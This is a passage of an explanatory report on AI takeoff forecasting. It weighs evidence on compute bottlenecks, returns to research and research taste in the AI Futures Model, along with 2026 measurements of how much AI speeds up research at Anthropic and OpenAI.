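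But Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. AIs told to improve a model of fixed size might find different improvements. Davidson had a related reason for lowering his estimate of r for fixed hardware: each new scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries. No experiment supports either explanation.

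### How much of the progress is data

Ho reviewed the evidence again in an essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Including error bars, estimates of yearly gains in pretraining efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess for all training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. His earlier method assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time, and correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Agreement between studies can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes three estimates that compute needs halve every six to eight months, but two are for training a model and the third is for running one.

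If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that algorithms alone can explain this, because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the difference comes from better training data, as Beren Millidge had argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Some of that gain is an accounting effect. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance for 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

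*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compared the compute savings from newer datasets and newer training recipes. Patel and Han picked one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10^19 operations per model, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching to the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Switching both cut it about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year), a third of what multiplying the two savings would give.

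If data matters this much, experiments might be less of a bottleneck. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could test many data improvements simply by training models on different selections of text. Ho notes that AIs improved considerably in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than new algorithms that need large scale.

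However, as Patel and Han acknowledge, experiments on small models may overstate the value of careful data selection. Small models have little capacity, so bad text crowds out good text, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger and messier dataset. Patel and Han add that most of their datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve a fixed archive only so far. After that, progress depends on new or synthetic data, which they did not test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that AIs would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

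### The returns to research with compute included

Ho and Whitfill's estimate that r is about 0.95 treats compute as an input to research alongside labor. Their formula divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of the combined input:

r = g(software) / [s × g(compute) + (1 − s) × g(staff)]

Here g is a growth rate in natural logarithms and s is compute's share of research spending. Software growth is estimated at 1.1 (about 3-fold a year). OpenAI's data give growth rates of 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold a year) and 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold). OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a compute share of 59%. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises that share to about 75%, and s is the average of the two, 0.67. Dividing software growth by the weighted growth of compute and staff gives 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85),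 or 0.95.

Once compute stops growing, only labor's third of this counts, or about 0.3. Ho's later guess of 10-fold yearly progress raises r to 2.0 and labor's part to about 0.7. That is still below the threshold of 1, and passing it would take 33-fold yearly software progress. If compute has a weight of 0.4, as AI 2027 and Greenblatt assumed, labor's part is about 1.3 and progress accelerates. But if half of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from scaling up old inventions, the 1.3 would fall to about 0.7. The available data can't establish any of these numbers precisely enough to show whether labor's part is above or below 1.

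The formula also counts only OpenAI's own researchers and chips, though the company uses ideas from universities and other companies. Those outside inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true r is probably somewhat higher.

Ho concluded in 2026 that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought before looking into scale dependence, though he didn't rule it out. In a footnote, he estimated a roughly 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson had estimated 10% to 40% for about the same event.

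### If experiment compute were the only input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the compute objection to its limit. They wanted to predict what slower growth in compute would do to AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI can complete half the time. Their model of algorithmic progress is the Jones formula with experiment compute E in place of research effort:

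Increase in A per year = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The formula has no term for labor, so a million superhuman researchers would make no more progress than today's staff on the same chips, and all of AI 2027's multipliers would be 1. With E fixed, progress would also slow as ideas got harder to find. If λ is 1 and r is 0.95, each doubling of efficiency would take about twice as long as the last.

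Whitfill and colleagues assume that labor is irrelevant and do not claim to have shown it. They say the assumption is open to dispute, but that it simplifies the mathematics and is plausible if compute is the main bottleneck. They also say that it rules out a software-only explosion from the start, and that their model holds only until such an explosion begins. Citing their forecast as evidence against *AI 2027* would therefore be circular.

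In the model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. Under those plans, an AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend up to 2025 continued.

To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AIs of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The AIs in each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line, with a similar slope for both families. This supports the link between training compute and what an AI can do, though Whitfill and colleagues note that other models would predict the same line. The comparison doesn't test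 whether researchers or experiments produce better algorithms.

With human labor added to the formula, as in an appendix, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix uses an exponent of 0.67 for labor, citing Ho and Whitfill, but their 0.67 is the share of compute. Correcting this would only move the answer closer to 50%.

That result holds because human staff grow slowly, by about 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. AI 2027's superhuman researchers supply 900 times as much labor, so the choice of formula matters a great deal. An exponent of 0.33 on labor makes research about 9 times as fast, and 0.67 makes it about 95 times as fast, before any discount for parallel work. The compute-only model can therefore be a good approximation when chip purchases slow down but a very poor one when research is automated.

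### Proposed trials

Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many, the compute objection would be much weaker. They also suggested controlled experiments on the role of data, and scaling studies to measure how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They warned that testing a method at frontier scale requires a training run that few organizations can afford.

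Patel and Han's study is an experiment of the last kind, and Gundlach and colleagues ran a scaling study on very small models. As of early October 2026, no company appears to have published a trial with random compute budgets, which Cunningham and colleagues also proposed.

In one experiment in *MLS-Bench* (2026), five AI agents tried to improve the pretraining of a 345-million-parameter language model. Each agent could use the compute of two full training runs for up to 20 exploratory tests, choosing the length of each test and a model size from 51 million parameters upward. The agents struggled to pick informative experiments and to turn the results into evidence that a method would work at larger scale.

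This suggests that the AIs of early 2026 lacked the skill that would relieve a compute bottleneck. It doesn't show how much a superhuman researcher could achieve with the same budget. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so some of the difficulty may come from the task itself.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AIs with human experts. The researcher being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes all the code, so differences in coding skill should matter little. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip. At typical efficiency that is about 6 × 10^19 operations, slightly more than the experiments in the original Transformer paper used. Tests of this size can show who chooses small experiments better, but not whether the winning methods would still work in a model that takes a million times more compute to train.

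## The authors' revised model (December 2025 to 2026)

At the end of December 2025, the AI 2027 authors replaced their April 2025 forecast with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that readers can adjust on a website. The new model centers on research taste, which the authors had already relied on for their highest multipliers. The April takeoff forecast assigned each milestone a speedup and held compute fixed, but the new model calculates the speedup continuously from equations while the company's compute grows. The authors say that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

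### From coding labor to algorithmic progress

The calculation starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As it grows, AIs can do a rising share of the coding tasks in AI research. The model assigns human coders and AI agents to these tasks in the most productive way and combines the results with a constant-elasticity function. The authors set rho for coding tasks at −2, which makes the tasks strong complements, so those that AIs can't yet do well limit total coding output.

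The authors then raise total coding labor to the power 0.5 because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. A hundred times as many coders are therefore worth the same as the original coders working ten times as fast. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. Together they determine how many experiments the company can run:

X = [a × (K^0.65)^rho + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^rho]^(1/rho)

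Here K is experiment compute and L is coding labor, and both equal 1 today. The median rho is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of about 0.87. This rho is within Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0, but it still puts a ceiling on research if compute is fixed.

Research taste, T, multiplies the value of those experiments, and software efficiency, A, grows according to the Jones formula:

Increase in A per year = constant × A^(1 − β) × T × X

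So the authors kept their position on taste. In the revised model, a shortage of chips limits X, but doubling T always doubles the pace of progress.

If coding labor were unlimited, research would go 15 times as fast as it does now with the same chips and taste. The authors are very unsure of this limit, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. The 15 and the rho of −0.155 imply a weight on compute of 15^(−0.155), or 0.66, which gives the following speeds:

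| Coding labor (today = 1) | Research speed with today's chips and taste |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 15 |

This is a large concession to the compute objection. A company that had already multiplied its coding labor by 10,000 would have to multiply it by a further 100 to get another 50% out of its chips.

### Comparison with multipliers of 5 and 25

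The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's whole coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding is 32 times as fast when this milestone arrives in the model's median case. In the formula for X, that coding speedup makes research as a whole only 2.7 times as fast.

Better research taste adds a little more to the speedup. Kokotajlo found that with his settings, AIs reach the taste of an AI company's median researcher when coding is about 10 times as fast. If such AIs replaced everyone with below-median taste, average taste would rise by about 12%. The total speedup at the Automated Coder milestone is then about 3, compared with AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder.

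Much of that difference comes from the choice of milestone, because a superhuman coder has to be far more efficient than an Automated Coder. With 30 copies per person, each 30 times as fast, it supplies coding labor worth 30 × √30, or about 164 times today's speed. The table applies the new equations to the old milestones, using this amount of coding labor and today's chips:

| Milestone | AI 2027's multiplier | Average taste (today = 1) | Speedup from the new equations |
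|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 1.12 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 46 | 180 |

These figures are reconstructed from the published median parameters, not taken from the simulation's output. The taste column uses the authors' assumption that top researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The superintelligent researcher is two more gaps of that size above the best human, so its taste is 51 times the median (3.7³) and about 46 times the average.

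The new equations roughly halve the multiplier of 25 but leave the other two fairly close to their old values. Reaching 25 at the superhuman researcher's level of taste would require coding to be about 16,000 times as fast as today. The ceiling on coding has little effect on the multiplier of 250, because nearly all of it comes from taste. The authors kept the idea of very large speedups but changed their estimate of how long AIs would take to reach them.

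### Why automated coding moved back

With Lifland's median parameters, the April timelines model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if the length of task that AIs can do grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model gives December 2031. The authors break down the larger gap of five years like this:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
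| Smaller effect from AIs speeding up research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to software progress | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The April model neglected diminishing returns, the error that Lifland later described on AXRP, and it overestimated the speedup from AIs that could do only part of the coding. When an AI was halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute, the April model also placed it halfway to the final speedup, both on a logarithmic scale. Halfway to a fivefold speedup on that scale is about 2.2. The new model gives a lower figure at that stage because the unautomated tasks still take time.

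About half of this second problem came from a bug in how the April model filled in the values between present AIs and the superhuman coder. The rest came from a choice of method the authors now consider too optimistic. They say that modeling improvements like these changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

Adding experiment compute accounts for only one of the five years, but the model depends heavily on compute once its growth stops. With Kokotajlo's parameters, an Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. One of the modelers tested what would happen if the company's experiment and training compute stopped growing:

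| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The April forecast estimated that takeoff would last about a year on fixed compute. In the new model, even the more aggressive of the two original authors gets a four-year takeoff if compute freezes in 2029. The comparison isn't exact, because the April forecast froze compute when the superhuman coder arrived, while this freeze comes two years before the Automated Coder. Still, a fast takeoff in the new model usually requires growing compute or rapidly improving research taste.

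In the test, a company that stops buying chips in 2029 keeps everything it bought in 2027 and 2028, so the halt delays automated coding by only about a year. By the modeler's rough calculation, experiment compute accounts for around 70% of the current growth in research effort, and human labor accounts for the rest.

### The taste-only singularity

Because coding can speed up research only so much, any lasting acceleration on fixed compute must come from better research taste. The authors call this possibility a taste-only singularity, in which AIs do all the research and each doubling of the research speedup takes less time than the one before, even though coding and compute no longer improve.

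Whether it happens depends on two rates. The authors assume that taste grows as a power of effective compute. With training compute fixed, this makes T proportional to A^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once. Putting this into the Jones formula gives:

Growth rate of A = constant × A^(m − β)

Growth accelerates if m is larger than β, that is, if improving the software raises the AIs' taste faster than it uses up the easy ideas.

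In Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition fails. Software efficiency has to double about four times (1 / 0.248) to double the AIs' taste. After those four doublings, the same proportional gain takes 2^(0.315/0.248), or 2.4, times as much research effort, because the remaining problems are harder. The AIs' taste has only doubled, so its next doubling takes 2.4 / 2, or 1.2, times as long. In general, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. This ignores the model's limits on how good taste can become, which would slow progress a little more.

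Lifland is very uncertain about both rates. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations with his parameters, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the April forecast, where each took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last. The authors now say that the April model used returns to research of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, both lower than the 4 in the forecast's text. With those returns, each doubling would take 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the last, respectively.

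By itself, Lifland's β of 0.315 is optimistic, because it corresponds to returns to research of about 3.2. Most of the change since April comes from m. The authors estimated m from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures, and this suggested slower gains in taste than they had assumed.

### Takeoff probabilities

Even without a taste-only singularity, many runs of the simulation reach superintelligence within several years, because the company keeps adding chips and AIs keep improving at coding. With Lifland's parameters, the median is about five years from the Automated Coder.

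Lifland then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. A takeoff of about a year, the April forecast's median, is therefore still possible in his view but no longer the most likely outcome. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

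One of Lifland's reasons is that the model omits a way to ease the compute bottleneck. A company with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research directions that depend more on thinking and less on experiments. In terms of the formula, his argument implies that the elasticity estimated from today's research is too low for a company that has time to change what it works on. But Lifland doesn't name a research direction that could take AI all the way to superintelligence with few experiments, and without one, the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

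Lifland raised the three-year figure from 43% to 60% mostly because AIs would also speed up the design and production of chips, and eventually the whole economy. This takes longer than improving software, but he thinks a year might be enough to matter. These effects would relieve a compute shortage by supplying more compute, so most of the increase is not evidence that AIs could manage without more chips.

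Kokotajlo also considered reasons to expect a slower takeoff, such as unknown mistakes in the model, but judged them weaker. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He wanted to examine serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen one after another however many chips are available, because the model treats experiment compute as the only one. He did not expect much evidence about takeoff over the next year, and he thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than parameter values.

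### How well can the model measure taste?

The model measures taste on a scale taken from human researchers. The median researcher scores 1 and the best in a thousand scores 3.7, with a smooth distribution between them. As an AI's effective compute grows, its taste rises along the same scale, and every further 3.1 standard deviations multiply its score by 3.7.

A commenter who had gone through the model with its authors questioned whether this works beyond the human range. On the model's scale, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has research ideas about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and the commenter had no idea whether that was right. The superintelligent researcher is at about this level, so the model's largest speedups depend on whether the figure is right.

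One of the authors replied with a survey of 12 people, to be taken "with a huge grain of salt." He used the answers to compare the value of one standard deviation near the top of the distribution with its average value between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Ratios this close to 1 support the scale among humans, but no survey of human researchers can show that it continues to nine standard deviations. He added that the limit on taste makes the model's growth slower than exponential at high levels.

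The commenter also objected to averaging the taste of everyone in the company. The few best researchers can set the direction for everybody else, so their taste probably matters more than an average implies. If so, AIs that replace weak researchers would help less than the model predicts, and an AI that surpassed the best person would help more. The author agreed that a simple average wasn't ideal and said they had planned to change it but ran out of time. The model also leaves out any benefit from combining human and AI judgment.

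Another commenter argued that taste, which researchers get from the results of experiments, also loses value as the field moves into unfamiliar territory. On this view, AIs could gain a one-time boost by absorbing everything human researchers know, but would then need new experiments to keep their taste current.

If that is right, a taste-only singularity is much harder to get than the model implies. In the authors' equations, taste depends on effective compute, so better software improves it even if the number of experiments never grows. If taste also depended on the number of experiments, a fixed stock of chips would slow the growth of both T and X, and m would be smaller. The size of the effect would depend on how well lessons from old experiments carry over to new methods and how much an AI can learn from each result.

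A third commenter suggested that if AI coding tools let researchers run more experiments, people and AIs might develop taste faster than in the past. This could speed up research for a while, but the extra experiments would require spare chips, which the commenter thought a company could get by moving compute from customers to research. The model can't represent that choice well because it divides compute among training, experiments and AI coders in fixed shares. One of the modelers doubted that these shares were optimal.

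The estimate of how taste improves over time also has a weakness, because it relies on AIs' past progress at other tasks. That is a reasonable place to start when nobody has a long record of AIs choosing experiments. But AIs can practice many of those tasks using few resources and get immediate feedback, while someone who chooses a large training run has to wait weeks for the result. The estimate could therefore make taste look easier to improve than it is.

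*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* avoids some of these questions. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, published this simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February 2026. Its assumptions are deliberately conservative, and it leaves out superhuman taste and the complete automation of coding. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

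Those numbers resemble AI 2027's later multipliers, but METR assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, so part of the speedup comes from having many more chips. The numbers suggest that AI research could speed up enormously in the 2030s without superhuman taste, but they aren't evidence that it could do so within a year on a fixed stock of compute.

### The forecasts of 2026

Some reporters took the December model as an admission that AI 2027 got its date wrong. In late January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident that AGI (roughly, an AI that can do almost anything a person can) would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Lifland told AXRP later that year that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median only when they started writing the scenario.

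The delay had begun to shrink by April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

In August, the authors added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive. They had previously extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a coding staff. One new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. A simple version of it has three parameters, for which Kokotajlo's medians are:

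- AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast.
- The gain over unaided coding, which is the speedup minus 1, doubles every 5 months.
- The Automated Coder arrives when coding is 20 times as fast.

The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, this takes 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

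This approach avoids having to interpret very long time horizons, but it still measures coding. In the formula for X, the 20-fold coding speedup makes research only about 2.4 times as fast on today's chips. A correct forecast of automated coding would therefore leave the severity of the compute bottleneck largely uncertain.

Two changes in the August update affect takeoff speed, in opposite directions. The first makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the earlier version, each new algorithm immediately raised the value of all the training compute the company had ever used. In the new version, it raises the value only of compute spent from then on, because the company has to train a model with the new algorithm before it benefits.

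A related analysis shows how strongly the time for takeoff depends on compute when training works this way. One of the modelers asked how much slower takeoff would be if a company had a tenth of the compute for training, experiments and AI researchers. The median answer was about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A simplified version of the equations gives:

Slowdown = 10^((e + β) / (1 + β))

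Here e is the percentage by which research effort falls when experiment compute falls by 1%. The slowdown is larger than the loss of research effort because a company with fewer training chips needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to improve. During takeoff, labor is so abundant that e approaches the compute exponent of 0.65. With Lifland's β of 0.315, the formula gives a slowdown of 5.4, close to the simulated result. In the April forecast, the authors had assumed that researchers with a tenth of their experiment compute would be only 2.5 times slower.

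The other change makes fast takeoffs more likely. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AIs' taste was improving faster than Lifland had thought. Halstead reported preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with answers that can be checked. Lifland raised his estimates of how fast taste improves and of the gap between the median and the best researcher:

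| | Rate of improvement in AI taste | Best researcher's taste (median = 1) | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

The last column is a rough calculation that uses Lifland's December value of β for everyone and assumes that his value of m at the time corresponded to the rate of 2.1. On those assumptions, Lifland's parameters don't quite produce a taste-only singularity, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's do. The authors' disagreement about whether software progress can accelerate without more chips thus depends on fairly small differences in numbers that nobody has measured well. An evaluation with checkable answers is a start, but it can't show whether AIs have good taste in experiments whose results take weeks.

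Halstead also adjusted the model's results for bottlenecks it might have missed. Real research has more steps that depend on each other than the equations represent, so in a quarter of simulations he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He also capped the length of many slow takeoffs, since AIs would probably speed up chip production. All of his and his coauthors' forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, without a deliberate slowdown.

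The AI Futures Project published another update on November 10, 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All," which would return the forecast to the year of the original scenario.

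## Measured speedups at AI companies (2026)

In 2026, AI companies had a large supply of AI research labor for the first time. *AI 2027* predicted that this labor would make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and 3 times as fast by January 2027. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast by early 2026 and twice as fast by January 2027.

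AI companies rarely measure directly how much AI speeds up their research. Instead, they count lines of code, test their AIs on small research tasks and ask employees how much more they get done.

### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives detailed figures on how the company uses its own AI, Claude:

| Measure | Earlier value | 2026 value |
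|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 | 8 in the second quarter |
| Self-reported output, compared with having no AI | – | About 4 times in March (median of 130 research staff) |
| Speedup of code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April |
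| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April |

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the reported 4x. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate their own speedup.

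The last row concerns research taste, but the test favored Claude because Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude what to do next. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, a Claude judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at seeing how to recover from a mistake, but the test doesn't show that it chose experiments better than the researchers did.

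In September, Anthropic published an index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work. The index doesn't measure how much longer the same work would have taken people, so it doesn't give a speedup.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI was running coding AIs on chips that could have run experiments, presumably because it thought the extra labor was worth more. That is some evidence against the view that research labor is useless without more experiments. It is weak evidence about how useful a thousand times as much labor would be, because the starting share was so small.

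In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which describes how its research team uses coding agents (Willison, 2026). The futurist Ramez Naam took OpenAI's data as evidence that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November summary of the debate.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

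The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company, using benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

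The measured speedup depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and that the speedup falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looks only at public models, leaving out unreleased ones, can argue that there was one jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace.

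Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speedup would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

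METR's figure is for overall progress, so it has to be converted before one can compare it with AI 2027's multiplier. Suppose that algorithms and compute each contributed half of progress before October 2025, and that compute kept contributing at the same pace:

1. Overall progress rises from 1 to 1.9. Compute still contributes 0.5, so algorithms now contribute 1.4.
2. If AI caused 80% of the increase of 0.9, progress without AI would have been 1.18, of which algorithms would have contributed 0.68.
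3. The multiplier is 1.4 / 0.68, or about 2.1.

The same calculation gives multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.7 for the ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9. The central value lies between AI 2027's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027, so the scenario was roughly on schedule by this measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says reality was several months ahead. That is true if AI gets credit for the whole doubling in overall progress, because the scenario doesn't reach a doubling until January 2027.

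This surprised some people. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to the same post. Anthropic's own estimates had also been lower. In its Opus 5.5 system card of September 2026, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, though according to the post it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, uses a twofold acceleration in progress as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic had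 already met it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A multiplier of 2 is too small to test AI 2027's later values, because almost all the ceilings implied by economists' estimates are above 2. If AI labor caused the acceleration, however, the multiplier is evidence against the most extreme version of the compute objection, in which extra labor achieves nothing.

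### More chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more chips. If Anthropic did so, some of the progress that METR credits to AI came from the extra chips.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and research compute both grow fourfold, progress is 4 times as fast. If only labor grew fourfold, progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Labor therefore accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He says this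 conclusion does not depend on the exact formula.

At 44%, the multiplier falls from 2.1 to about 1.4. This correction is necessary because, under AI 2027's definition, both versions of the company have nearly the same compute. With the correction, the scenario would have been somewhat behind schedule in October 2026.

The argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so its strength depends on how many research chips the company actually added. Research compute had already been growing quickly for years, so only growth above that trend can explain why progress sped up. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions other sceptics who thought that spending on compute had grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

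### Why so much code brought so little speedup

According to The Indian Express, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the company's algorithmic progress was only about twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

A shortage of chips would explain the gap. Under the formula in the AI Futures Project's revised model, coding 8 times as fast makes research on the same chips about 1.9 times as fast. METR's finding is roughly what one would expect if compute is a bottleneck.

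But exaggerated surveys could produce the same result. If staff were 12 times as productive and research is now 2.1 times as fast, labor has a weight of only about 0.3 in a Cobb-Douglas function (12^0.3 is about 2.1), close to Ho and Whitfill's one-third. If they were only 3.5 times as productive, the weight is 0.6, as AI 2027 and Greenblatt assumed. Progress on fixed compute is much less likely to accelerate by itself with a weight of 0.3, so better surveys would be useful.

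Slow code review is another explanation. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck once its engineers began merging much more code. Faster review would help even if the company had no spare chips. Anthropic has begun to use Claude to review code too, and estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The extra code may also be less valuable than the old code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have assigned a person to that job for four years, so Anthropic gained less than four years of useful work. People also use Claude to build exploratory tools they would otherwise have done without.

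Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that the amount of code can grow only so much if each line requires a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on this other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they write. For an eightfold rise, the other work must have taken at most an eighth of their time. If it took more, either AI sped it up too or each line of code now gets less thought. Less thought per line would help explain why code grew so much faster than progress.

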